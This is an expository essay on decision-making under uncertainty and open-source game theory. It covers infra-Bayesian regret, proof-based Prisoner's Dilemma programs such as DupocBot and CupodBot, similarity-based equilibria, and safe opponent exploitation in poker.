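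In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the true hypothesis might be that the opponent cooperates with probability 0.6 to 0.9 if the agent cooperates, and 0.1 to 0.3 if it defects. With the usual payoffs, the expected payoff is at least 1.8 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting. Someone who knew the hypothesis but not the adversary's choices could therefore guarantee an expected 1.8 a round by cooperating. Kosoy and Pathak define regret as the shortfall from this guaranteed amount.

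Kosoy and Pathak give an algorithm for a special case in which payoffs and constraints are linear. It runs in polynomial time, and its total regret over *T* rounds grows roughly as √*T*, so the average shortfall per round approaches zero. No learner can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. They also show that several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard, so these probably have no fast algorithm.

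This result helps an agent that can't describe its opponent completely, but the benchmark is modest. If the opponent above always cooperates with probability 0.3 when the agent defects, defecting is worth 2.2, yet a learner that gets 1.8 has no regret. The learner also needs many rounds, so the result doesn't help it choose in a single game.

### Does an agent always have odds?

A Bayesian can object that an agent always has probabilities, whether or not it acknowledges them. On this view, the agent's probability that its opponent will match is the price at which it is indifferent between buying and selling a ticket that pays $1 if the opponent matches. Savage gave this view a foundation by proving that anyone whose preferences meet his conditions acts as if they had a single prior.

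An agent whose range for *m* is 0.2 to 0.6 doesn't have such a price. It will pay up to 20 cents for the ticket but won't sell it for less than 60. It can therefore miss a certain profit. Suppose there is also a ticket that pays $1 if the opponent *doesn't* match. The agent will pay up to 40 cents for it, because its lowest probability for that outcome is 0.4. If someone offers it the two tickets one after the other at 45 cents each, it will refuse both, although together they cost 90 cents and are certain to pay $1. It would accept them as a pair, but when it refuses the first, it may not know that the second is coming.

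The usual reply is that an agent can be made to give odds without having any good reason for them. If it forgot its answer and someone asked again, it might give different odds. Sinn complains that Savage's approach doesn't tell the agent which probabilities to hold, and tries to fill the gap by defending equal weights under complete ignorance. But equal weights depend on how the agent divides its list of possibilities. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), an interviewer raised a version of the original objection, asking what an agent would lose by averaging over its set of probability distributions. Kosoy answered that averaging turns the agent back into a Bayesian, which has guarantees only for environments that match something in its prior.

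The Bayesian can respond that the ends of a range are often as arbitrary as a single number. This is a fair objection to a range the agent has made up, but sometimes an agent knows a limit and nothing more. Suppose the organisers of a tournament guarantee that 35% of the programs will match the agent's move, and say nothing about the rest. Under maxmin expected utility, cooperating is worth at least 3 × 0.35 = 1.05 and defecting is worth at least 1, so the agent cooperates. It doesn't have to exclude reversers or estimate how common they are.

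A Bayesian agent that divides the other 65% equally among the three remaining types values cooperating at 1.7 and defecting at about 2.73, so it defects. By the Bayesian's estimate, the cautious agent gives up more than one point on average to raise its guaranteed payoff by 0.05. The cautious agent can reply that this estimate depends on the equal division, which the organisers' guarantee does not support.

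## Programs that must act when prediction fails

An agent that can't predict its opponent has to fall back on some rule, such as maximin or minimax regret. If the agent is a program, its designer must write that rule into the code, because the program has to return a move even if it can't produce a prediction. The move it returns in that case is its default action.

The critic in the June 2010 exchange thought a program that cooperates by default can't be part of a Nash equilibrium. Researchers have since worked out how several such programs play against each other, and the critic was right about only some of them.

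### Submitting a program instead of a move

Suppose two players each submit a program to play the Prisoner's Dilemma for them. Each program receives the other's source code and then returns "cooperate" or "defect". A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose which programs to submit.

Two programs that always defect are in equilibrium, and so are two copies of CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Caspar Oesterheld, who has written several papers on the subject, told Daniel Filan in episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that the setting dates from about 1984 and that researchers reinvented it perhaps three times. All the early papers found CliqueBot.

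Trivial differences between programs stop CliqueBot from cooperating. If one player's version has an extra space, the two programs defect against each other. The same happens if one player writes "if the programs are the same, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Players who can talk beforehand can agree on the exact text, but two people who write their programs independently will almost never produce the same text.

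A more flexible program could run its opponent's code and copy the result. But if both players submit such a program, each one runs the other, which runs the first again, and neither ever returns a move. To avoid this, a program must at some point stop trying to predict and take a default action.

### Defecting unless there is a proof of cooperation

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that search for mathematical proofs about each other. DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", goes through every possible proof of up to *k* characters. It cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects.

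Against a program that always cooperates, DupocBot finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and so cooperates too, if *k* is large enough for the proof to fit. It never cooperates with an opponent that defects, because a sound proof system proves only true statements. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls such a program unexploitable. The paper studies FairBot, an earlier version of DupocBot with no limit on the length of proofs.

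Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough. This outcome is harder to predict, because each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and neither has a rule for cooperating first. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty members what the two programs would do, around 95% guessed that both would reach their search limits without finding a proof and defect.

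The reason is Löb's theorem, which also led the agent in the five-and-ten problem to take the $5. If the statement "both programs cooperate" had a short enough proof, each DupocBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, and so both would cooperate. One can prove this conditional from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, the statement then has a proof, and both searches find it.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself, so it doesn't need an endless series of programs proving things about each other. Let Ψ be the sentence "if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate".

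1. Suppose that Ψ has a proof. Putting this proof together with the fact that it exists gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
2. Both programs find that second proof, so they cooperate.
3. Steps 1 and 2 show that if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate. But that is Ψ, so Ψ now has a proof.
4. Since Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate.

The usual form of Löb's theorem places no limit on the length of these proofs, but a real program must eventually stop searching. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version for proofs of limited length. This version guarantees that two DupocBots cooperate for every *k* above some threshold.

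Two copies of DupocBot are also in equilibrium. DupocBot doesn't cooperate with defectors, so a player facing it can never get 5, and no program does better than the 3 that another DupocBot gets. Unlike CliqueBot, DupocBot can cooperate with versions of itself in other programming languages. Barasz and colleagues show that in the unlimited case the two programs can use different proof systems, as long as both systems contain the facts the argument relies on.

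### Cooperating unless there is a proof of defection

CupodBot, short for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection", has the opposite default. It searches for a proof of up to *k* characters that its opponent will defect against it, and it cooperates if it finds none. It never defects against an opponent that cooperates, so it seems the more cooperative of the two programs and the more likely to reach mutual cooperation with a copy of itself.

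But the argument from Löb's theorem also works with the actions swapped. If "both programs defect" had a short enough proof, each CupodBot would find a proof that the other defects, and both would defect. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof, so for large *k* two copies of CupodBot defect and get 1 each. All the searches succeed in both matches, so no program uses its default action. Each program's rule makes one prediction self-fulfilling, and CupodBot's rule does this for defection.

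CupodBot's default of cooperating matters when it meets an opponent whose defection is hard to prove. In an example from Critch and colleagues, a CupodBot with a limit of 10 characters plays a program that always defects. No proof that short exists, so CupodBot cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, it would find a proof and defect. A player who knows the limit can still beat it by writing a program that defects but has code so tangled that any proof of its defection is too long.

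Tangled code doesn't help against DupocBot, which defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. A program that cooperates but is too tangled for DupocBot to find a proof gets 0 instead of 3, so players facing DupocBot have a reason to make their cooperation easy to verify.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot would defect against CupodBot and that CupodBot would cooperate, but left this as an open problem. The two programs look like mirror images, which suggests that they make opposite moves, and DupocBot can't be the one that cooperates because it is unexploitable. This argument is incomplete because both programs use the same proof checker, which isn't guaranteed to treat the two actions alike. For example, a fact about cooperation might have a slightly shorter proof than the matching fact about defection.

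*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) closes the gap by specifying a proof system in which the actions are interchangeable. The system has one constant for each action and an axiom that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. Swapping the constants everywhere in a proof gives another valid proof of the same length.

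DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it, and CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects against it. Swapping the actions turns one statement into the other, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, which contradicts the proof DupocBot found. Both searches must therefore fail, so DupocBot defects by default and gets 5, while CupodBot cooperates by default and gets 0.

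This result holds for every value of *k*, and Duclaux and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. The result assumes their proof system and an equal limit for both programs. A CupodBot with a far larger limit could prove what DupocBot does by writing out DupocBot's entire search, and would then defect whenever DupocBot did.

Here is what the program on the left earns for its player against each opponent, with the usual payoffs and a large *k*.

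| | DupocBot | CupodBot | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DupocBot** | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| **CupodBot** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Always cooperates** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Always defects** | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

The critic's claim is correct for CupodBot, since no pair of programs that includes it is an equilibrium. A best reply to CupodBot, such as DupocBot, earns 5 and leaves the player who submitted CupodBot with 0. That player could have guaranteed 1 by submitting a program that always defects. If both players submit CupodBot, either could also go from 1 to 3 by switching to a program that always cooperates.

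### Why a failed search is hard to verify

A default action also affects how easily an opponent can predict a program. If a program cooperates because its search for a proof succeeded, that proof can help convince others that it will cooperate, but if it cooperates because the search failed, an opponent has to establish that none of the candidates it checked was a valid proof, which can take much longer.

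Duclaux and colleagues show that there is no general way to prove the result of a failed proof search within the search's own length limit. Imagine a program that cooperates if it finds a proof of at most *k* characters that it defects against itself, and defects otherwise. It can't find such a proof, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be wrong, so the search fails and the program defects. If the result of a failed search could always be proved within *k* characters, there would be a proof of that length that this program defects against itself, and its search would have found it.

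A failed proof search can affect cooperation. Suppose a program cooperates with every opponent except CupodBot, and searches for a proof of at most *k* characters that its opponent is CupodBot. When it plays DupocBot, it finds no such proof and cooperates. But DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove, also within *k* characters, that this search fails. Whether such a short proof exists is related to an open question about how long a proof a system needs to show that it contains no short contradiction. If no proof fits within the limit, DupocBot defects even though the other program cooperates.

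The same difficulty arises for PrudentBot, a program by Barasz and colleagues that improves on FairBot. FairBot gets only 3 against a program that always cooperates, when it could get 5 by defecting. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and copies of itself, and defects against programs that always cooperate. To check how FairBot treats a defector, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot's proof search fails. Peano arithmetic can't prove this, because that would require proving its own consistency, so PrudentBot uses a stronger system for this check.

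Programs can also search for proofs about what follows from their own moves, which is closer to estimating q_C. Critch and colleagues describe a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. This program is unexploitable, and two copies of it cooperate by the same argument as for DupocBot.

The reverse version defects if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's defection, and otherwise cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues prove that it defects against every program once *k* is large enough, although Critch and colleagues thought it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. If the reverse version finds a proof of this implication, it defects, which makes the implication true whatever the opponent does, because a false condition implies anything. By Löb's theorem, it therefore does find a proof. In effect, the program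 treats q_C as 0 against every opponent, even one that always cooperates.

### A default that the opponent can't trigger

CupodBot fails as a strategy because its opponent can make its prediction fail. A program can avoid this by deciding at random when to stop predicting.

In 2019, Oesterheld introduced such a program, ε-grounded FairBot. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the simulated move. When two copies play, each simulation may start another, but every program in the chain has a probability ε of cooperating without running a simulation, so the chain is certain to end. With ε set to 0.05, a program starts a chain of 19 simulations on average. The last program cooperates, and each program above it copies that move, so both players get 3 every time.

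If the default were defection, the last program would defect, the others would copy it, and both players would get 1. Cooperation between these programs therefore depends on a cooperative default, even though each program acts on it directly only 5% of the time.

To test whether two copies of ε-grounded FairBot are in equilibrium, suppose one player switches to a program that cooperates with probability *p*. The remaining FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*. With the usual payoffs and ε at 0.05, a program that always defects gets 5 in one game out of 20 and 1 in the rest, averaging 1.2. As long as ε is at most 1/3, no value of *p* earns more than the 3 from always cooperating.

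Two copies of ε-grounded FairBot therefore form an equilibrium, although each sometimes cooperates without using any information about its opponent. This means the critic's claim does not hold in general. A defector can still exploit the program, which cooperates with it 5% of the time, but this lowers the program's average payoff only from 1 to 0.95.

The equilibrium depends on the opponent being unable to influence when the default applies. If the program also cooperated whenever a simulation timed out, an opponent could exploit it by running slowly and then defecting. A designer could have the program cooperate after a random stop but defect after a timeout.

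In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out that this method can fail to end with more than two players. With three players, each program may simulate two others, so each simulation leads to 2 − 2ε new ones on average. If ε is 0.05, that is 1.9, and the tenth level has more than 600 simulations on average. The process is certain to end only if ε is at least 1/2, which would mean cooperating without simulating the others at least half the time.

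### Predictions instead of proofs

The post *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* considers programs that receive probabilistic predictions of each other. One of them, NicerBot, cooperates with a slightly higher probability than it expects from its opponent. When two NicerBots play each other, their probabilities of cooperating rise until both cooperate with certainty.

NicerBot is not a best reply to itself. If its margin is 0.05, it still cooperates every time with an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time. That opponent averages 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 5 = 3.1, more than the 3 a second NicerBot would get.

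The post proposes ProbabilisticFairBot, which receives a single predicted move and copies it. The predicted move is "cooperate" with the probability that the opponent cooperates. If the prediction is blank, the program cooperates.

When two copies play each other, their predictions can be accurate whether both cooperate 0%, 30% or 100% of the time, so accuracy alone doesn't determine what happens. The post uses a long hypothetical series of moves to choose among these possibilities. The first player receives a blank prediction, and each later player receives the previous move as its prediction. Since ProbabilisticFairBot cooperates on a blank, every later move is also cooperation. This default action determines which prediction is correct, but it is never the reason for a move in the actual game, where a blank prediction has probability zero.

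According to the post, ProbabilisticFairBot is unexploitable in the sense that it never cooperates with a higher probability than its opponent does. With the usual payoffs, no opponent in this framework can therefore average more than 3 against it. An opponent gets 5 when it defects and ProbabilisticFairBot cooperates, and 0 when the reverse happens. The second outcome is at least as likely as the first, so together they average at most 2.5. Two copies are therefore in equilibrium, which is another exception to the critic's claim.

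However, a commenter doubted that the framework was realistic, because real programs would have to produce the predictions themselves. An opponent might behave like ProbabilisticFairBot whenever the series of predictions is finite and defect when it is infinite. To guard against this, each program would have to prove that the other follows the rules of the framework. Two programs that could prove this with Löb's theorem might as well use the theorem to cooperate directly. I find this objection convincing about implementation, but it doesn't affect what happens if accurate predictions are available.

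### Must a program be a best reply to itself?

These examples use equilibrium as a test of a good program, which is what the critic wanted. The defender in 2010 denied that a strategy has to meet this standard.

Suppose two players divide ten dollars using programs that read each other's code. Each program names a whole number of dollars. If the numbers add up to ten or less, each player gets the amount their program named. Otherwise, both get nothing. Suppose one program always chooses the number that earns the most against the opponent it sees, and asks for 5 when it meets a copy of itself. Against a program that always asks for 9, it asks for 1, because any other number would earn nothing.

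This program isn't in equilibrium with itself, because either player could instead submit the program that always asks for 9 and get $9 instead of $5. Someone who requires equilibrium will say that the program is badly designed because it gives opponents a reason to do this. The argument for taking the dollar is that the opponent's program has already been submitted and asks for 9 whatever happens, so refusing only loses a dollar.

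Whether the agent should give in depends on why it faces that opponent. If a designer wrote the demanding program after working out that the agent would give in, the agent's policy helped bring about the demand. An agent that reasons about its policy, as Wei Dai's does, should take this into account and refuse. If the designer never considered the agent, refusing doesn't make such programs rarer.

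An agent may not know which situation it is in. Suppose a share *f* of opponents would ask for $9 in any case, and the rest would ask for $9 if the agent would give in but $5 if it would refuse. An agent that gives in always gets $1. One that refuses gets nothing from the first group and $5 from the second, for an average of $5(1 − *f*). Refusing is better when *f* is below 0.8.

Equilibrium is therefore a reasonable requirement when opponents choose their programs in response to the agent's, but otherwise requiring it may lower the agent's payoffs for no benefit. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, DupocBot meets the requirement and in doing so gives up 2 points against every program that always cooperates.

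Equilibrium is also a weak test, because so many programs pass it. In the ten-dollar game, a program that always asks for 9 is in equilibrium with one that always asks for 1. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any outcome in which each player gets at least what they could guarantee alone. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, one such outcome has one player always cooperating while the other defects two times out of three, for average payoffs of 1 and 4.33. Two players may also write programs for different equilibria, and those programs can then defect against each other, as two different CliqueBots do.

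### When programs see only how similar they are

Players can rarely read each other's full code. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) studies programs that receive only a number showing how different they are. Each player picks a threshold, and their program cooperates if the reported difference does not exceed it. The reported difference is the distance between the two thresholds plus random noise, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, separately for each player.

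If both players choose a threshold of 1, the distance is 0 and the noise never exceeds 1, so both programs always cooperate. If one player lowers their threshold to 0.9, the distance becomes 0.1, and that player's program cooperates only when the noise is 0.8 or less, which is 80% of the time. The other program still has a threshold of 1, so it cooperates when the noise is 0.9 or less, which is 90% of the time. Lowering the threshold therefore makes the opponent defect too, though only half as often as the player who lowered it.

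Whether this keeps the players cooperating depends on the payoffs. In one of the paper's examples, the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, so a player always gains 1 by defecting and always loses 3 when the opponent defects. A player who lowers the threshold to 0.9 gains 0.2 × 1 and loses 0.1 × 3, for a net loss of 0.1, so both players keep their thresholds at 1.

With the usual payoffs, the same signal isn't strong enough for full cooperation. Defecting against a cooperator now gains 2 instead of 1, and a player who lowers their threshold to 0.9 raises their average payoff from 3 to 3.08. In the most cooperative equilibrium with equal thresholds, both thresholds are 2/3. Each program then cooperates two-thirds of the time, and each player averages about 2.56, less than 3 but much better than the 1 from mutual defection.

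Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that with a suitable measure of difference, a similarity signal supports the same range of outcomes as full access to the code. This range includes very unequal outcomes, but they show that more natural measures rule these out in some games. In a symmetric game where each move adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, the best equilibrium is unique and gives both players the same payoff if the measure meets a few conditions. One is that it never rates a different program as closer than a copy.

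Finding the cooperative equilibrium is a separate problem. Two randomly initialized neural networks, each repeatedly trained to do as well as possible against the other, generally learned to defect. They reached partial cooperation when each was first trained to cooperate with copies of itself and defect against random opponents.

### Programs that receive beliefs

Duclaux and colleagues propose a more general form of partial observation. Each program receives a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be, instead of the opponent's code. If the distribution puts all its weight on the right program, this is the same as reading the code. If the distribution is the same for every opponent, it gives the program no information about which one it faces.

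Partial information about the opponent's program provably makes no difference if players can deviate without detection. Suppose each player could replace any program they submit with one that makes a different move but looks the same to the opponent. Then the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game, provided each player submits a single program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players defect. An opponent's program can reward cooperation only if it receives some sign of whether the player's program cooperates. Knowing which language the program is written in, for instance, doesn't help if a defector could use the same language.

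DupocBot needs a new rule when it receives probabilities for its opponent's possible programs. In the paper's version, it adds up the probabilities of the programs that it can prove would cooperate with it, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold α. A higher α makes it more cautious. This version can be exploited, because the actual opponent may be one of the programs it considered unlikely.

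Duclaux and colleagues tested the effect of information with eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. Each player scored 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 3 for defecting alone and −1 for cooperating alone. When programs could read each other completely, the game had equilibria with full cooperation, equilibria with full defection, and one in which both players chose programs at random and both cooperated with probability 11/18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player chose DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. They also simulated populations in which higher-scoring programs became more common, and every population they tried ended in full cooperation.

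They then reduced the signal's information about the opponent, on a scale from 1 (exact identification) to 0 (no information). Cooperation ended abruptly. With α at 0.8 and a signal based on how programs behave, full cooperation was an equilibrium at an information level of 0.48, and every simulated population reached it. At 0.47, every equilibrium was mutual defection. With α at 0.5, a level of 0.14 was enough, or 0.07 if the signal was based on the text of the code. With α at 1, the programs cooperated only if they could identify their opponents exactly.

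These figures depend on which eight programs took part and on how the researchers treated two matches whose results depend on the open question about proof length. The researchers assumed that the proofs didn't fit. When they assumed the opposite, full cooperation was still possible with enough information, but it no longer appeared at a single clear threshold.

### How strongly one program must respond to the other

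Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, describe a program by a single number that its player can adjust gradually. Raising this number makes the player's own program more likely to cooperate, and it also makes the opponent's program more likely to cooperate, because each program responds to the other's number. The coupling, γ, is the strength of the second effect relative to the first.

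Suppose both programs start out cooperating half the time, and a player makes a small adjustment that raises their own probability of cooperating by 0.01. With the usual payoffs, this costs the player 0.015 on average if the opponent's probability stays the same. But the opponent's probability rises by 0.01γ, which is worth 0.035γ to the player. The adjustment pays if γ is above 0.015/0.035 = 3/7, or about 0.43. In general, the threshold is

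γ* = (T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S).

This 3/7 is also the probability of a matching opponent that an agent needs when an independent opponent would cooperate half the time. In both cases, the agent weighs what it loses by cooperating against what it gains from the opponent's response, and the opponent's starting probability of cooperating is 1/2.

The threshold applies only near that starting point. If both programs already cooperate with probability *x*, a small increase in that probability benefits a player when γ is above (1 + *x*)/(4 − *x*), which rises to 2/3 as *x* approaches 1. Two players with γ at 0.5 who make equal adjustments will therefore move towards cooperation at first, but stop when both cooperate two-thirds of the time. The noisy similarity signal led to the same result because there too the opponent's probability changed by half as much as the player's own. Todorov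 and colleagues therefore test separately whether full cooperation is an equilibrium, by holding the opponent's number at its maximum and checking that a player can't gain by lowering their own.

They also let neural networks learn the coupling along with the players' numbers. Networks that started with a coupling of 1.5 learned to cooperate, but those that started with no coupling didn't do so reliably, even though they could represent the same cooperative programs.

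## How exploitable a policy is: worst case, average case and between

In June 2010, the critic objected on grounds of equilibrium and also argued that an agent that cooperates under complete uncertainty is exploitable. "Exploitable" has two technical meanings, one a yes-or-no test and the other an amount.

### Two meanings of "exploitable"

In work on programs that read each other's code, a program is unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects. DupocBot meets this definition, but ε-grounded FairBot does not, because it occasionally cooperates with defectors, no matter how little payoff it loses by doing so.

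Researchers who write poker programs measure an amount instead. Two-player poker is zero-sum, which means that one player wins exactly what the other loses. Such a game has a value, the average payoff a player gets when both use equilibrium strategies. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, define the exploitability of a strategy σ as the furthest it can fall below that value:

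ex(σ) = max [*v* − *u*(σ, τ)].

Here *v* is the value, *u*(σ, τ) is the average payoff of σ against an opponent's strategy τ, and the maximum is over all τ. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the value is 0. An agent that plays each move with probability 1/3 averages 0 against any opponent, so its exploitability is 0. An agent that always plays paper loses every game to an opponent that always plays scissors, so its exploitability is 1.

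Requiring a Nash equilibrium makes sense in a zero-sum game. An equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the value of the game whatever the opponent does, even if the opponent is following a different equilibrium. Equilibrium strategies in other games don't generally have this guarantee. When two programs divide ten dollars, a program that always asks for $9 is part of an equilibrium, but it gets nothing against a copy of itself because the two requests total more than $10.

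To use the same measure in the Prisoner's Dilemma, one can replace *v* with 1, the most a player can guarantee. An agent that is certain to cooperate may get 0, so its exploitability is 1, the highest possible in this game. It would still be 1 if the payoffs were 300 for mutual cooperation and 500 for lone defection, because the measure leaves out everything the agent might gain.

The worst-case measure also treats every opponent as hostile. In a zero-sum game this is harmless, since an opponent that wants to do well for itself has to hurt the agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two aims can require different moves. An opponent can hold DupocBot to 1 by defecting, but it then gets 1 itself when it could have had 3, so only a hostile opponent would do it. Against an agent that cooperates unconditionally, selfish and hostile opponents both defect, so that agent should expect its worst case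 from any selfish opponent that can predict it.

### What the comparison with algorithms establishes

The defender replied to the critic by comparing opponents to the inputs of an algorithm. Quicksort, for example, sorts a list by picking one item, separating the smaller items from the larger ones, and then doing the same to each part. If it always picks the first item, it needs about 11,000 comparisons on average to sort 1,000 items in random order. It needs 499,500 if the list is already in order, because each step separates only the picked item from the rest.

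If quicksort always uses the first element as its pivot, an adversary that knows this, as Omega would, will submit a sorted list every time to make it run slowly. Programmers use quicksort despite this worst case, and an agent can likewise accept a policy that would do badly against the most damaging opponent. If the agent defects only because cooperating might leave it with 0, it is assuming the worst possible opponent, and it needs evidence for that assumption as it would for any other.

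This is a good reply to the critic, but it doesn't show that the agent should cooperate, because the average depends on the distribution of opponents. If they choose at random by tossing fair coins, the agent should defect. If they are a mixture of matchers and unconditional defectors, it should cooperate only when more than a third are matchers. Moving from the worst case to the average removes one argument for defecting, but the agent still has to find out what kinds of opponents it faces.

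Bad cases can also be common when nobody is looking for them. People often sort a list, add a few items and sort it again, so quicksort is often run on lists that are already nearly in order, which is a bad case for it. Most of Hofstadter's friends defected, though they weren't looking for a weakness in any particular player.

Quicksort can guard against an adversary by picking its pivot at random. Every list then takes about 11,000 comparisons on average, so the adversary has no bad list to submit. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move at random a third of the time likewise leaves an opponent nothing to exploit. Randomizing gives no such protection in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, because an unconditional defector doesn't need to find a weakness in the other player's policy.

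### Acting on a suspicion

Suppose the agent thinks its opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper would win half the games and lose a quarter, for an average score of 0.25 per game. But if the opponent actually always plays scissors, the agent would lose every game.

One compromise is to play paper with probability λ and otherwise choose among the three moves with equal probability. On average, the agent then gains 0.25λ if its belief is right and loses λ to an opponent that always plays scissors. With λ at 0.2, it gains 0.05 or loses 0.2. If those are the only two possibilities, the agent should set λ above zero when it is more than 80% sure of its belief. This threshold is the same for every λ, so it doesn't determine how large λ should be.

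The agent can do better by keeping rock at one third and moving some probability, *t*, from scissors to paper. If its belief is right, it gains 0.25*t* from playing more paper and another 0.25*t* from playing less scissors, which does badly against so much rock. Its worst loss is *t*, against an opponent that never plays rock. It therefore gains 0.5 for each point it risks, twice as much as with the first method. The first method gains less for the same risk because it takes part of the extra weight on paper from rock, the move that beats scissors.

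Johanson and colleagues devised a general way to find such compromises, the restricted Nash response. The agent imagines a modified game in which the opponent must follow the agent's model with probability *p* and can otherwise play as it likes. The agent then plays an equilibrium strategy of the modified game. In their example, the opponent is a new version of a program, and the agent has a model of the old version. The agent expects 75% of hands to go as before, so it sets *p* to 0.75.

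In rock-paper-scissors, with the same belief about the opponent, the method gives these results.

| Value of *p* | Rock, paper, scissors | Average gain if the model is right | Worst average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Above 8/9 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

When *p* is below 2/3, the opponent can use its free games to play enough paper and scissors to cancel its bias towards rock, so the agent has nothing to exploit. When *p* is above 8/9, the agent triples its possible loss to increase its gain by only 0.08.

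Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy with the same exploitability or less does better against the model. At equilibrium in the modified game, the opponent's free play does the agent as much harm as possible. Another strategy that is no more exploitable does at least as well against that free play. If it did better against the model, it would be a better reply overall, and the agent's strategy couldn't have been part of an equilibrium.

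In 2004 Peter McCracken and Michael Bowling proposed finding such strategies directly, by choosing the best reply to the model among all strategies that risk no more than a fixed amount. The calculation was too slow for games much larger than rock-paper-scissors. Computing a restricted response requires solving only one modified game, and Johanson and colleagues could compute each of theirs for poker in less than a day.

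### What it is worth in poker

Johanson and colleagues tested the method on two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player that folds every hand loses 750. A player that is better than another by 10 typically needs over a million hands to be 95% certain of finishing ahead.

They first built programs to beat particular opponents, without any restriction, usually basing each on five million observed hands. These programs did very well against their targets and badly against almost everyone else. For example, a weak program called A60 lost by 93 to a program that plays close to equilibrium, but beat every specialised program except the one designed to beat it.

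They then computed restricted responses to the same opponents, choosing *p* so that each response had an exploitability of about 100. The table compares three programs. A80 is another weak opponent, and the last column includes all eight opponents in the tournament.

| Program | Against A80 | Against A60 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A80 | 1,048 | −557 | −148 |
| Restricted response to A80 | 293 | 22 | 46 |
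| Near-equilibrium program | 41 | 93 | 56 |

The restricted response keeps over a quarter of the winnings against A80 and avoids the heavy losses against other opponents. But it averages less than the near-equilibrium program, which uses no opponent model. So whether the agent should use its model depends on how likely it is to meet A80. If the other seven opponents are equally likely, the near-equilibrium program is the best choice, based on the tournament results, when the chance of meeting A80 is below about 16%. The restricted response is best between 16% and 30%, and the full best response is best above 30%.

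A restricted response also suffers less when the model of the opponent is slightly wrong. Two of the opponents came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run. The full best response to the first opponent won 106 against that opponent, while the full best response to the second won only 75 against the first. The corresponding restricted responses won 111 and 105 against the first opponent.

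In a last experiment, Johanson and colleagues tested a program that chose among four counter-strategies during a 1,000-hand match, according to how well each was doing. Its opponents were two competition programs that they hadn't used to build it. The program won more than the near-equilibrium program did when it chose among restricted responses, but did poorly when it chose among full best responses. The restricted responses evidently exploited weaknesses that many poker programs share.

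### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted response that departs from equilibrium usually risks earning less than the value of the game from the first hand. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) showed that in some repeated games an agent can exploit a weak opponent and still expect at least the value of the game overall, whatever the opponent does. The agent plays an equilibrium strategy until the opponent gives it a gift, a move that loses even against that strategy. It can then depart from equilibrium to exploit the opponent, risking up to the amount it gained from the gift.

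An opponent can't give gifts in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, because an agent that plays all three moves with equal probability averages 0 against anything. If the opponent also has a fourth move that loses to everything, and plays it once, the agent is 1 point ahead of the game's value of 0. The agent can then play paper for certain in one round, since a loss would only bring it back to 0. It mustn't count a round it won by luck towards this lead, because it could just as easily have lost.

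Exact equilibrium strategies cannot be computed in practice for the largest forms of poker. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, Jeary and Turrini (2023) adapt safe exploitation to an agent that has only an approximate equilibrium strategy. They replace the value of the game with the worst payoff that the agent's own strategy could yield, and the agent tries to exploit its opponent without falling below that payoff.

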